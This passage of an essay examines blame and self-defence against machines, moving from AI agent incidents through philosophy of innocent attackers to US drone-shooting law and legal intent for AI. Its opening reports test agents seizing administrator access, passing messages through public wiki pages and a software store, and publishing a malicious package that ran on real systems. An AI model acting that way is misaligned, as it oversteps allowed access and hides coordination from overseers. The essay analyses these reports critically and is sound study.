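Other incidents fit the pattern. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them, and some agents had used public wiki pages, which would not interest a thief, as message boards. In an Anthropic case, the setup instructions for a test mentioned a software package that didn't exist. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the agent published a malicious package, which then ran on 15 real systems. But the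 idea of a "shortcut" is loose enough to explain almost any choice of victim after the event. To test it properly, researchers would have to name the likely targets beforehand, or run the same tasks with one condition changed, for example by telling the agents truthfully that only the flag counts.

OpenAI could have predicted trouble without a theory of the agents' motives. On 26 June, agents in an earlier run, which were already using an internal software store to leave each other messages, gained administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI began investigating, replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and allowed tests to restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were leaving each other messages again.

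The new agents couldn't have read the old messages, so they weren't continuing an earlier group's plan. The tendency must have come from the model, its training or the task. OpenAI could make the same comparison that the guard with two sites had to make, by changing the defence and seeing whether the behaviour came back. It came back within a day, which was a good reason to plan for an adversary. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a related criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He says that OpenAI relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained a new capability.

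### Assigning blame

The agents' motives matter much less to who was at fault. OpenAI's responsibility depends on what its staff knew and could have done, and would be the same if the agents had wanted the solutions instead of the scoring rules. The staff knew about the June breach and restarted the tests anyway. The company has conceded that it missed early warning signs. OpenAI also said in a technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, so it had suitable tools and wasn't using them on this test.

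Salvaggio fears that "rogue" lets companies blame a machine. It could have that effect, and an experimenter could test this by giving readers two versions of the same news story and asking who was at fault. But attributing a motive can also make a company look worse. If a bull has already broken through a fence to reach the next field, the farmer can't excuse a second escape by saying that the bull wanted to be there, because he knew that and should have built a better fence. Salvaggio makes a similar argument when he writes that anyone who optimises a model to find exploits should expect it to find them. His case against OpenAI depends on the attack having been foreseeable, and one way to foresee it was to ask what the agents would try to do when they couldn't solve their tasks.

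Saying "the model only did what we asked" can also be an excuse, if it makes an attack sound like the normal operation of a product. Neither phrase determines how much care OpenAI should have taken. Whether a court could treat a program's aims as its owner's intent is a separate legal question.

The intentional stance may be more helpful here when people apply it to the company rather than to the agents. Cappos says competition gives AI developers little incentive to add safety controls unless their rivals do the same. If he is right, blame, fines and lost customers could change what a developer does before its next test. Blaming the agents would change nothing, because an agent can't learn from blame after its run has ended, and only the developer can retrain the model.

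## Falling Person and the attacking machine: the morality of defence

Hugging Face could shut out OpenAI's agents without first deciding whether they were to blame. Defending yourself against a blameless person is harder to justify, because people have a right not to be killed. Suppose a gust blows a woman off a cliff while you are lying at the bottom. If she lands on you, your body will break her fall, so she will live and you will die. You can't move in time, but you have a ray gun that would vaporise her in mid-air. She doesn't want to hurt you, and she isn't doing anything except falling.

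Robert Nozick, the philosopher who imagined the Martians, described a version of this case in 1974, and philosophers now call the woman Falling Person. Most people think you may fire, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why. The explanation matters for machines because a machine without a mind, like the falling woman, endangers people without meaning to.

### May you fire at Falling Person?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common ways of justifying harm to another person. One is to show that the harm is the lesser evil. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, an engineer may divert it onto a track where it will kill one. That person still has a right not to be killed, but saving five lives outweighs it. The lesser-evil argument can't justify firing at Falling Person, because you would kill one person to save only one.

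The other justification is liability to defensive harm. A person is liable if they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in another's defence. A jealous man who tries to murder his rival is liable. If the rival can survive only by killing him, the attacker has no grounds for complaint and no right to fight back. Philosophers disagree about whether Falling Person is also liable.

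Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, argued that you may kill someone who will otherwise kill you, even if that person is not at fault. In her first case, a man who hates you is chasing you around a meadow in a truck, and you may destroy the truck with an anti-tank gun. In the second, the driver is chasing you only because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. Thomson thought you could still fire, so the driver's guilt can't be what made it permissible. In the third, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards you as you sunbathe on your deck. You can save yourself by shifting your awning, but this will deflect him onto the road below and kill him. Thomson thought you could do this too, even if the wind had pushed him.

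Her explanation covers all three cases:

1. You have a right that this person not kill you.
2. Unless you kill him, he will kill you and so violate that right.
3. He therefore has no right that you not kill him.

The second step is the doubtful one. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, Jeff McMahan (1994) pointed out that Thomson treats a right as simply a limit on what other people may do. Such limits can apply only to someone capable of respecting them, so neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can violate a right. Falling Person has no more control over where she lands than a boulder would, so it is hard to see how she could violate one either.

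One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with Frances Kamm, is that Falling Person, unlike the boulder, is a moral agent, and moral agents can fail in their duties without choosing to. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch and then forgets has broken the promise, even if forgetting was beyond her control. This reply saves Thomson from having to say that boulders violate rights. But the comparison isn't very close, because the person who forgot could have written the lunch in her diary, whereas Falling Person could have done nothing about the wind.

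Thomson's account also has trouble with people who are merely in the way. Someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire is presumably liable to defensive harm. If fault and agency don't matter, someone who blocks it by accident should be liable too, but Thomson didn't accept this. In one of her examples, you are running from a gunman and reach a bridge that will hold only one person. A man is already on it, and she thought you clearly may not rush on and topple him off.

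McMahan and Michael Otsuka independently argued in 1994 that you normally may not kill Falling Person. *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan 2018) restates the argument in three steps. You may not kill an innocent bystander to save one life. There is no morally important difference between a bystander and a nonresponsible threat, meaning a person who endangers another without being morally responsible for it. Therefore, you normally may not kill a nonresponsible threat to save one life. Otsuka holds that people are responsible for a threat only if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger, and Falling Person isn't in control.

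The conclusion is hard to accept in some cases. McMahan describes a boy of about 12 whom an army has kidnapped, lied to and drugged. The boy is about to kill a soldier fighting in a just war. McMahan grants that, according to common sense, the soldier may shoot the boy, but his argument implies that the soldier normally may not.

Helen Frowe rejects the second step. She argues that killing a bystander to save yourself means using him, for example as a shield, whereas killing Falling Person only removes a danger. McMahan replies with another bridge case, in which a murderer is chasing you and a hiker stands between you and safety. Shaking her off the bridge would not use her for anything, but it would still be wrong. Frowe doesn't count someone in the hiker's position as a bystander, but she agrees that you may not kill the hiker to save one life. So they disagree about whether it matters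 that Falling Person's own body would kill you, while the hiker would only block your escape.

According to the culpability account, which Kimberly Ferzan has defended, only blameworthy people are liable. Falling Person is therefore not liable, and neither is a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable even though she isn't to blame. She chose to drive knowing it was risky, so it is fairer for the harm from her bad luck to fall on her than on the pedestrian.

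| Account | Murderer | Careful driver | Falling Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability (Ferzan) | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Responsibility (Otsuka, McMahan) | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Causal (Thomson) | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Some philosophers think that you may fire at Falling Person even if she isn't liable, because people may give their own lives extra weight. She would then be equally justified in firing back. Thomson objected that this would allow you to defend yourself but not allow a stranger to defend you. If the permission also covered people you love, she added, a man might lose his right to a defender because he was too boring for anyone to love. She also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't allow a starving prisoner to eat a baby. Supporters have proposed principles to rule out such cases, but these tend to have surprising implications in other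 cases.

### An empty lorry

In a variant of Thomson's truck case, you still have the anti-tank gun, but nobody is inside the truck and the program steering it has no experiences or interests. The truck heads straight for you and turns whenever you turn.

The objection about boulders no longer matters. Thomson needed Falling Person to violate a right in order to explain how she had lost one of her own, but the empty lorry never had any rights to lose. Otsuka and McMahan have no reason to protect it, and neither do those who hold the culpability account. Theories that tie self-defence to the attacker's guilt explain only how a person can lose the protection that people normally have, so they don't rule out defence against a mindless lorry that never had it.

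Force still has to be necessary and proportionate, meaning not out of scale with the harm it prevents. You shouldn't blow up somebody's lorry if you could step behind a concrete wall instead. Just stepping aside won't save you, because the lorry, like the heat-seeking missile, turns when you do. Thomson thought that proportionality forbids killing a person to save your wallet or hat. You also shouldn't destroy an empty lorry to save your hat, but only because the lorry is worth much more.

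The owner also has a claim to compensation, because people who suffer a loss as the lesser evil are usually entitled to it, as homeowners are when a government demolishes their houses to build a road. McMahan's argument about the careful driver counts against this claim, because the owner sent a heavy machine onto the road knowing that it could go wrong. Critics reply that taking a small, reasonable risk isn't enough for the driver to forfeit her life, but their objection is much weaker when the owner would lose only a lorry.

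Bystanders keep all their rights. In an example of Thomson's, a trolley is rushing towards you and you could blow it up, but the explosion would also kill a bystander beside the track. Thomson thought you clearly may not do so. The same is true if a lorry is pursuing you instead. If the lorry were about to hit five people, killing one bystander to stop it might be the lesser evil, as it is when an engineer diverts a trolley from five people towards one.

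### A passenger in the cab

Suppose a man is asleep in the cab and your shot would kill him. Although Thomson's account is the most permissive of the three, it may protect him best in this case. She held that anyone who plays no causal part in the danger is a bystander. A passenger who happens to be on board seems to fit that description, so on her account you would not be permitted to fire.

The case is less clear if he ordered the lorry and told it where to go. He then helped cause the danger, though perhaps not enough for Thomson to stop counting him as a bystander. On McMahan's responsibility account he looks rather like the careful driver, because he chose to set a risky machine in motion. The culpability account would protect him unless he did something blameworthy, such as ignoring a warning light. Both accounts would protect a sleeping child whom someone else had put in the cab.

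The lorry behaves the same way in all these versions, so you can't tell which one you are in by watching it. You probably won't know how the passenger came to be there either. So you have a strong reason to look for a way to stop the lorry without destroying it.

### A system that might matter morally

Now suppose the cab is empty but the system running the lorry might have interests of its own. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests in its own right. So a system could merit consideration even if it turned out to feel nothing.

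In the first case, the system certainly has moral status, but a fault has cut it off from the steering. It doesn't control the lorry, so, like Falling Person, it fails one of Otsuka's conditions. On the responsibility account, you normally may not destroy it to save one life. Thomson's account would let you destroy it, provided it is the kind of thing that can violate a right. If Kamm's reply is correct, only moral agents can. A system that could suffer but couldn't understand a duty would then be more like the tiger, and Thomson would need a different explanation of why you may kill it.

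The responsibility account also lets you fire if the system is of sound mind, controls the lorry and knows that it is about to kill you. The account therefore lets you destroy a system that has no mind or one that understands what it is doing, but not one that can be a victim and can't be responsible, such as a system that can suffer but has no idea that pedestrians can be hurt.

In practice, you wouldn't know whether the system had moral status. Let *q* be the probability that destroying it would be as bad as killing Falling Person. Firing destroys the system for certain and gives you a 90% chance of survival. You could instead throw a strip of spikes across the road, which would leave the system unharmed but save you only 70% of the time. Many people think that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one, so let *k* be how many times worse it is. The expected moral costs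 are:

- Firing: *kq* + 0.1
- Throwing the spikes: 0.3
- Doing nothing: 1

Firing is better than throwing the spikes when *q* is below 0.2 ÷ *k*, and better than doing nothing when *q* is below 0.9 ÷ *k*. The table gives the probability of moral status below which firing is the best option.

| Your alternative to firing | Killing is no worse than failing to save (*k* = 1) | Killing is five times worse (*k* = 5) |
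| --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes | 20% | 4% |
| Nothing | 90% | 18% |

These thresholds depend on made-up numbers, and some philosophers would object to weighing rights by probabilities at all. But the example shows that having a gentler alternative can matter as much as the choice between moral theories. It also shows that if the system isn't responsible, someone who accepts the responsibility account has to estimate *q*. Someone who accepts Thomson's account doesn't, at least when firing is the only way to survive and the system would be a moral agent if it had moral status, because the system then either has no rights or is about to violate yours.

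McMahan (1994) thought defenders should be more careful with innocent attackers than with guilty ones, which is useful advice for uncertain cases. In his view, a defender who can retreat from an innocent attacker just as safely as kill him must retreat. A defender who can reduce the danger to almost nothing by disabling the attacker may have to accept the small remaining risk. With software, an operator can often stop a program and keep a complete copy of it, an option nobody has with Falling Person. If the system turns out to matter morally, somebody could start it again. Stopping it could still wrong it, but probably much less than deleting every copy.

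### Defence before an attack

The lorry was already moving, but developers often want to deal with a dangerous system before it does anything. Bradley and Saad discuss this by imagining a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, in 2080. By the time the company releases her, there is good scientific evidence that she is conscious. To make her safe, the company tests copies of her, alters those that choose badly, and deletes many of them.

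Bradley and Saad argue that this was not self-defence. The company deleted many copies at an early stage, when they were too confused to threaten anyone, and even the later, competent copies posed no immediate and significant threat. Bradley and Saad compare deleting the competent copies to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could lead to a catastrophe if misused.

The comparison depends on Emma's moral status. If a manufacturer discovers that one of its 1,000 lorries will attack pedestrians and can't tell which, it should take them all off the road. Scrapping 999 harmless lorries is expensive but doesn't wrong them, whereas killing 1,000 scientists to stop the one who would build a weapon would be monstrous. Developers therefore need much better evidence before they act against systems that might matter morally, and evidence of what a system can do isn't enough. Repeated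 tests of its behaviour would be better. Some of the copies in the story have failed such tests, but failing a test doesn't by itself harm anyone.

Acting early also makes it harder to show that destruction is necessary. If a lorry is ten metres away and you have one second to act, you may have only one option. A company worried about what a system may do next year can restrict its access, keep it switched off or redesign it. Bradley and Saad count confinement as a wrong too, because Emma is innocent. But people sometimes confine the innocent to protect others, as when they quarantine a healthy traveller who may have caught a dangerous disease. Quarantine seems easier to justify than killing the traveller, as long as it is humane and no longer than necessary.

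### When the defender made the threat

Bradley and Saad admit that Emma may be much more dangerous than any ordinary person if the company releases her without testing. But they argue that the company can hardly plead self-defence for destroying her, because it created her knowing the risk.

Similar cases involving only people support them. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man under attack destroys his own Taser, which leaves him no way to stop the attacker except to shoot him dead. He can't reasonably claim that he had to kill. In another, a man insults his rival's mother so that the rival will try to punch him and he can punch back. Ferzan thinks the man who gave the insult has lost the right to defend himself against that punch. The company's excuse seems even weaker, because Emma didn't choose to exist, whereas the rival did choose to throw a punch.

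But suppose a copy of Emma escapes and is about to cut the power to every hospital in a city. The patients had no part in creating her, and they haven't lost their claim to protection. Thomson argued that when you may kill an attacker in self-defence, a third party may usually do it for you, because the reason doesn't depend on who you are. If any stranger may stop Emma, it would be strange to forbid the company's engineers to do so, who may be the only people able to reach the switch. Because the engineers caused the danger, they have a stronger duty than a stranger to end it. Even if Emma is no more responsible than Falling Person, destroying her could be the lesser evil if it saves thousands of patients.

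This reply allows the makers to defend others, but their earlier actions still count against them. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that when an attacker isn't to blame, a defender's past choices make defence harder to justify without ruling it out. The company might therefore have to accept more risk and expense than a stranger would to avoid destroying Emma.

McMahan imagines two miners trapped underground without enough air for both. One of them caused the collapse on purpose to kill the other, and he has a small oxygen tank. McMahan thinks the innocent miner may take the tank, even though its owner will die, because the person whose wrongdoing made a loss unavoidable should suffer it. This suggests that Emma's makers, though they needn't lose their lives, should lose their profits if that is the only way to preserve her existence.

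The reply works for an emergency, but not for a company that plans from the start to create thousands of copies and delete the ones it doesn't like. The company could avoid those deaths by not creating the copies. Bradley and Saad's argument is therefore a convincing reason not to make such systems, or to make far fewer of them, but it doesn't show that the makers must stand by during an attack. If a system has no moral status, its makers can scrap it without having to plead self-defence, and they probably should if it is dangerous.

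### Imagined malice

Someone who thinks that the lorry hates him may want to punish it, but punishment is no part of defence, even against a person. Thomson pointed out that if you could blow up the murderous driver because he deserved it, you could do so even when you didn't need to. McMahan likewise distinguishes liability from desert. A liable attacker should suffer harm only if somebody has to, whereas desert is a reason for him to suffer it even when everyone is safe.

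If the lorry slides into a ditch and can't get out, your right to fire at it ends. Anyone who keeps firing destroys the owner's property and evidence that engineers could use to find out what went wrong. If the system might have moral status, they may also seriously wrong it. The same applies to a developer who deletes a model in anger after it has been contained.

Imagining malice in a machine can also distort decisions during an attack. McMahan holds that you have no duty to retreat from a guilty attacker, especially in your own home. Someone who mistakes a malfunctioning machine for such an attacker may stand his ground and destroy it when he could have closed the door.

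Treating a machine as a wrongdoer may also endanger bystanders. Some philosophers think that preventing a wrong is worth more than preventing an equal amount of accidental harm. If they are right, rescuers are permitted to cause more harm to innocent people when saving victims from arson than from a fire started by lightning. The harm an empty lorry threatens is accidental, like the lightning's, unless a person set the lorry on someone. A defender who sees the lorry as a murderer could persuade himself to accept a bystander's death that he would otherwise have thought disproportionate.

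Some philosophers also defend fighting back when it can't succeed. They argue that a man surrounded by killers may shoot one or two of them before he dies, because this protects his honour or protests against the wrong. If a lorry with no mind is about to kill him instead, it hasn't insulted him, so he would do better to spend his last seconds looking for a way out.

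## Shooting down a drone: what the law allows

In American law a drone is somebody's property, just as an empty lorry is. Anyone who destroys one without an excuse may have to pay the owner and may also have committed a crime. A court considers what the person who damaged the machine reasonably believed and how the damage compares with the harm that person feared, and it doesn't need to decide whether the machine had rights.

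### A privilege to damage property

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) worked out how these rules apply to robots. They thought it obvious that people may usually use force against a physical attack, so they concentrated on machines that trespass or appear to be spying. They were mainly interested in tort law, which determines who must compensate whom. In GE's interview *Robot Law* (2016), Froomkin explained that the right to self-defence is really a privilege, meaning a defence against a claim the drone's owner would otherwise have.

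The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of the common law that American courts often follow. Under its rule on defending property, a person may damage someone else's property if he reasonably believes this is necessary to protect his own, and if "the harm inflicted is not unreasonable as compared with the harm threatened" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Man arrested for shooting down a neighbor's drone*).

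The law values life far above property, so the comparison is easy when a machine threatens someone's body. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, point out that a person may destroy a robot that poses a fairly minor physical threat, though in most circumstances they may not answer a punch with lethal force. In a summary of their draft article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*, Froomkin and Colangelo allowed that the law might have to reconsider robots' status as property if robots became conscious, or perhaps even if they could simulate consciousness convincingly.

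When a machine threatens only property, Froomkin and Colangelo describe the test as largely a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a drone is hovering over a greenhouse and will do *H* dollars of damage with probability *p*. The drone looks as if it is worth *V* dollars, and shooting at it would do *B* dollars of harm to other people on average. Shooting is then reasonable only if, roughly:

*p* × *H* > *V* + *B*

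If the greenhouse would suffer $10,000 of damage, the drone looks worth $1,500 and nobody else is nearby, the owner may shoot when *p* is above 15%. If stray shot and falling wreckage would do $2,000 of harm to the neighbours on average, *p* must be above 35%. No court would calculate this precisely, and the law makes allowances for people who have to decide in a hurry. But the inequality shows why Froomkin and Colangelo think that merely flying over someone's land never justifies shooting a drone down. The drone will nearly always be worth more than the small damages for a harmless trespass.

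Under this test, manufacturers would also have a reason to make cheap robots look expensive. If the same drone looked as if it cost $300, the owner could shoot it when *p* was only 3%.

### What the defender can't see

Zhu and colleagues imagine someone walking home alone at night with a robot rolling quietly behind. The robot keeps a constant, polite distance, then speeds up to overtake. The walker thinks they are being stalked and hits the robot. The robot was harmless, but the law may well excuse the walker, because a mistaken belief can still be reasonable.

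Uncertainty makes this kind of mistake easier to excuse. An engineer who recognised the drone over the greenhouse might know that the chance of damage was only 1%, while a neighbour who had never seen one might reasonably put it at 20%. On the figures above, with nobody else nearby, only the neighbour could lawfully shoot it down. Froomkin and Colangelo identified seven problems in the existing law. The University of Miami School of Law's *A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on "Self-Defense Against Robots"* notes that all seven involve some kind of uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. A landowner may not know what a drone is carrying, what it is worth, or how low it must fly before it is trespassing.

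People usually judge a stranger's intentions from familiar signals. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man then attacked him with a knife. Because stepping back is a widely understood sign of withdrawing from a fight, Rowe had regained his right to defend himself. Robots' movements have no such settled meaning. In one experiment they discuss, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a human more when the human approached slowly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the law should require less to justify force against a robot than against a person.

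The right to use force against a drone depends on what a frightened person may assume. Phillips (2014) quotes Froomkin as writing that "if one is entitled to assume the worst", the victim of a trespassing robot will often be allowed to use force unless there is persuasive notice that the robot is harmless. That condition matters because someone who assumes the worst will shoot far more often than someone who weighs all the possibilities. If Walmsley and O'Madagain are right that people tend to pick out the worst of several motives, a rule that lets people assume the worst would excuse the resulting mistakes.

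Privacy is the most disputed ground for using force. Froomkin and Colangelo argue for a broad privilege, because a spying drone will have left before any court can act and the victim may never get the recordings back. They were proposing a rule more than describing settled law. Zhu and colleagues write that American common law has not yet accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defence. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo says tort law generally "frowns on self-help", and that a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, to someone else or perhaps to their property to justify force. In Government Technology's *Robotics Law Expert Weighs in on Drone Regulations and Drunk Droning*, he says that if someone takes a baseball bat to a drone at their window, the two sides could sue each other, one for trespass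 and the other for the broken drone. He adds that self-defence would excuse the blow if the drone had flown at the person's face.

Froomkin and Colangelo propose rules to reduce the uncertainty. They would ban armed robots, so that people would have less reason to fear being shot. Mobile robots would carry lights, a registered serial number, and markings to show whether they could record pictures, sound or wifi signals. Drones would also carry a radio chip that people could read from the ground. Once an owner had declared a robot harmless in the standard way, a court would presume that force against it was unreasonable.

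They admit that the scheme's weakness is cheating, since even a few false declarations could make it reasonable to distrust them all. They therefore want penalties like those for altering a car's identification number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has since introduced something similar to the radio chip. Its remote identification rule requires most drones to broadcast an identification number and their position. But the broadcast doesn't reveal whether the drone has a camera, so it is more useful for tracing the owner afterwards than for deciding whether to be afraid.

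### An orchard in California

On 28 November 2014, Eric Joe was flying a home-built drone near his parents' house in Modesto, California, when someone on the neighbouring property shot it down with a 12-gauge shotgun. Joe asked the neighbour, Brett McBay, to pay about $700 for repairs. McBay refused, and Joe took him to small-claims court.

Accounts differ on why McBay shot the drone. According to GeekWire, Joe recalled McBay saying he had thought it was a "CIA surveillance device". Joe told Vice that McBay said to the judge that he wanted peace and quiet. In Quartz's *Shooting down drones in the US will cost you, rules court*, McBay said he believed it was photographing his three children in his back garden. On Froomkin and Colangelo's approach, the last reason might justify force in the countryside if the belief was reasonable, but a wish for quiet almost certainly wouldn't.

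BBC's *Court decides wrangle over shot-down drone* reports that Joe produced GPS data showing the drone over his parents' walnut orchard, while McBay claimed it was over his own land. The court found that McBay had "acted unreasonably in having his son shoot the drone down" wherever it was, and awarded Joe $850.

Froomkin's *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015) disputes that the drone's location was irrelevant. Froomkin argued that McBay should pay if the drone wasn't over his land. If it was, the answer should depend on what he reasonably thought it was doing and whether the shot or the crash endangered anyone. This objection seems right, although it wouldn't have helped McBay if the GPS data was accurate. The case didn't settle when a landowner may shoot at a drone that is trespassing, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts anyway.

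### A back garden in Kentucky

On 26 July 2015, William Merideth shot down a $1,500 drone near his home in Hillview, Kentucky. He told WDRB, a local television station, that he first saw it about 10 feet off the ground, looking under a neighbour's canopy. He fetched his shotgun and waited until it was hovering over his own property. The drone's owner, John David Boggs, denied that it had flown low or spied on anyone. His flight record showed it hovering near Merideth's home for around 30 seconds at a height of more than 200 feet.

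Merideth judged the drone by how it moved. He said it would have been different if it had "just kept moving", but it stopped overhead. He told the station he didn't know whether Boggs "was looking at the girls" or looking for something to steal. McBay also feared that somebody was using the drone to spy. Both men suspected a person's motives, so neither needed to believe that the machine itself wanted anything.

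Police arrested Merideth for criminal mischief and wanton endangerment, but a state judge dismissed the charges and said he had a right to shoot. The drone's height should have mattered a great deal under the reasoning in Froomkin and Colangelo's article, because flying at 10 feet to see under a canopy is good evidence of spying, while a pause at 200 feet could have almost any explanation.

Boggs then sued in federal court for the cost of the drone. He also wanted a declaration that it was an "aircraft" in federal airspace and that property owners couldn't shoot at it there. In March 2017 the judge dismissed the case without deciding any of this, calling it a "garden variety state tort claim". Morrison Foerster's *In a Victory for the “Drone Slayer,” Federal Judge Rejects Pilot’s Attempt* (2017) explains that Boggs's claim for damage to his property arose under Kentucky law. Federal airspace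 would matter only if Merideth replied that he had been defending his land and Boggs answered that the drone was above it. A federal court can't take a case just because the defendant may raise a defence that involves federal law.

So the best-known American drone shooting produced no ruling on how high a landowner's rights extend, or on whether Merideth owed Boggs $1,500.

### Federal law on damaging aircraft

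Even if a privilege protects a shooter from a neighbour's claim for damages, it may not protect them from prosecution. Morrison Foerster warned in 2017 that attempting to destroy or disable an aircraft, including an unmanned one, was a federal crime, although prosecutors had not charged Merideth with it. At the time, an Oklahoma state senator was proposing to protect property owners from civil liability for destroying drones within 400 feet of their property, but such a law couldn't override the federal offence.

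Congress has since made exceptions for officials. The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 let the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security disable or destroy drones that threatened certain protected places and events. In December 2025, the defence authorisation act for 2026 extended similar powers to state and local police with the necessary training. Neither act allowed landowners to shoot down drones.

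### Hostile intent at sea

A ship's crew may have much less time than Merideth did, and much more to lose. US standing rules of engagement let forces defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which the rules define as the threat of imminent force. Sailors can't observe what a distant operator is thinking, so they have to infer the threat from an aircraft's course, speed and height, what it might be carrying, and how it responds to warnings.

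On 3 February 2026, an F-35C fighter from the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln shot down an Iranian drone over the Arabian Sea, about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast. The American military said the drone had "aggressively approached" the carrier with "unclear intent" and kept flying towards it despite measures to de-escalate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. shoots down Iranian drone that approached aircraft carrier, military says*, 2026).

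Iran's Tasnim news outlet said that the drone had been on a lawful reconnaissance mission in international waters and had sent back its pictures before losing contact. TWZ could not verify this (*F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone (Updated)*). This account is compatible with the American one, because a drone sent to photograph a ship and one sent to attack it may both fly straight towards it. TWZ notes that the model named by the Americans may be able to carry small munitions, and that Iranian-backed Houthi forces had previously targeted American warships with explosive drones.

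The false-alarm inequality from the rustling-bush example helps explain why a navy might shoot down a drone in self-defence while calling its intent unclear. Suppose that letting an attacker through does 100 units of harm. If shooting down a harmless crewed aircraft does 25 units, the ship should fire when the probability of an attack is above 20%. If shooting down a harmless drone does only 1 unit, the threshold falls to about 1%. TWZ makes the same point without numbers, and adds that governments are also readier to fly drones provocatively because drones carry no crew.

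With a threshold this low, most of the drones the ship destroys may be harmless. Each is only a machine, but governments may take its loss seriously. American officials warned that the February incident could lead to conflict, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US F-35 Shoots Down Iranian Drone near Aircraft Carrier*.

Warnings can reduce these mistakes, but they work less well on drones. Suppose a hostile aircraft ignores warnings 95% of the time and a harmless piloted one ignores them 5% of the time. If an aircraft ignores a warning, the odds that it is hostile rise by a factor of 19, so an initial probability of 10% becomes 68%. A harmless drone might fail to respond half the time, because its operator hasn't received the message or has lost the connection. In that case, a failure to respond raises the probability from 10% to only about 17%. A crew that interprets a drone's failure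 to respond as it would a pilot's will overestimate the chance of an attack.

### The drone's intent or the operator's

The American statement attributed the unclear intent to the aircraft. If someone in Iran was steering it, the intent was that person's, and the drone, like a shell, had no aims of its own. The operator might instead have programmed the route beforehand and stopped paying attention. Froomkin mentioned in the GE interview that some drones fly home by themselves when they lose their signal, and a fault in that system could send one towards a carrier without anyone intending a threat. A more advanced weapon might choose its own target, so its operator could intend an attack without having a particular ship in mind.

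To decide whether to fire, the crew needs to predict what the drone will do. It doesn't need to know which of these cases is true, because the drone can be equally dangerous in all of them. When Marines on USS Boxer brought down an Iranian drone in 2019, the official description was that it had come within a "threatening range", which refers to the drone's position rather than to anyone's state of mind.

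The operator's intent matters more after the ship has shot the drone down. If a commander ordered an attack, he can send another drone, and the ship should prepare for him to learn from the first attempt. If the drone strayed because of a fault, retaliation would harm people who had attacked nobody. International law allows a state to use force in response to an "armed attack". Fiveson (2020), in *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law*, complained that there had been little discussion of how unmanned technologies would shift the line between war and peace. The crew's judgement that the drone showed "hostile intent" is a reason to stop it, but doesn't prove that a government has decided to start a war.

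### Intent without a mind

Investigators can look for a drone operator who intended what the drone did, but there may be no such person behind an AI system's actions. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay proposed that courts should sometimes treat those actions as intentional anyway and hold identifiable human principals responsible. The system would not become a legal person, and their argument doesn't depend on whether it has experiences.

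Gervais and Nay point out that the law often assigns intent without looking into anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said afterwards that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Companies can commit crimes that require intent, although a company has no mind. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law uses intent for several purposes, such as deciding who is bound by a contract or how much blame somebody deserves. They would therefore ask separately for each purpose whether to count an AI system's conduct as intentional.

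Suppose a firm tells a drone to collect footage that viewers will like, and the drone learns to hover outside bedroom windows. The tort of intrusion upon seclusion generally requires an intentional intrusion, but nobody at the firm intended one. A court that followed Gervais and Nay could treat the drone's repeated return to the windows as intentional for this tort and make the firm pay.

In a 2024 essay that Gervais and Nay cite, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. On their view, a court does not need to find intent in the drone, because the law can hold people to a standard of reasonable behaviour. The court would ask whether the firm had taken enough care in designing, testing and supervising the drone.

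One of Gervais and Nay's own examples partly supports this objection. American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without any human reviewing them. Gervais and Nay say the necessary intent comes from people's decision to use the system for transactions. The program's behaviour determines what the parties agreed to, but the program doesn't need to have intended anything.

Their proposal still has an advantage if the firm tested the drone thoroughly and couldn't have foreseen what it would learn. A claim based on carelessness would then fail, and the family in the bedroom would get nothing. But counting the filming as intentional would put this firm in the same legal position as one that had ordered the filming. A rule that made firms pay for such harm regardless of fault would compensate the family without accusing anyone of spying.

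The accusation matters most in criminal law, where intent can determine whether someone goes to prison. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay turn to offences of recklessness and endangerment, which concern the risks people took when they deployed the system. Ayres and Balkin recommend a very similar approach.
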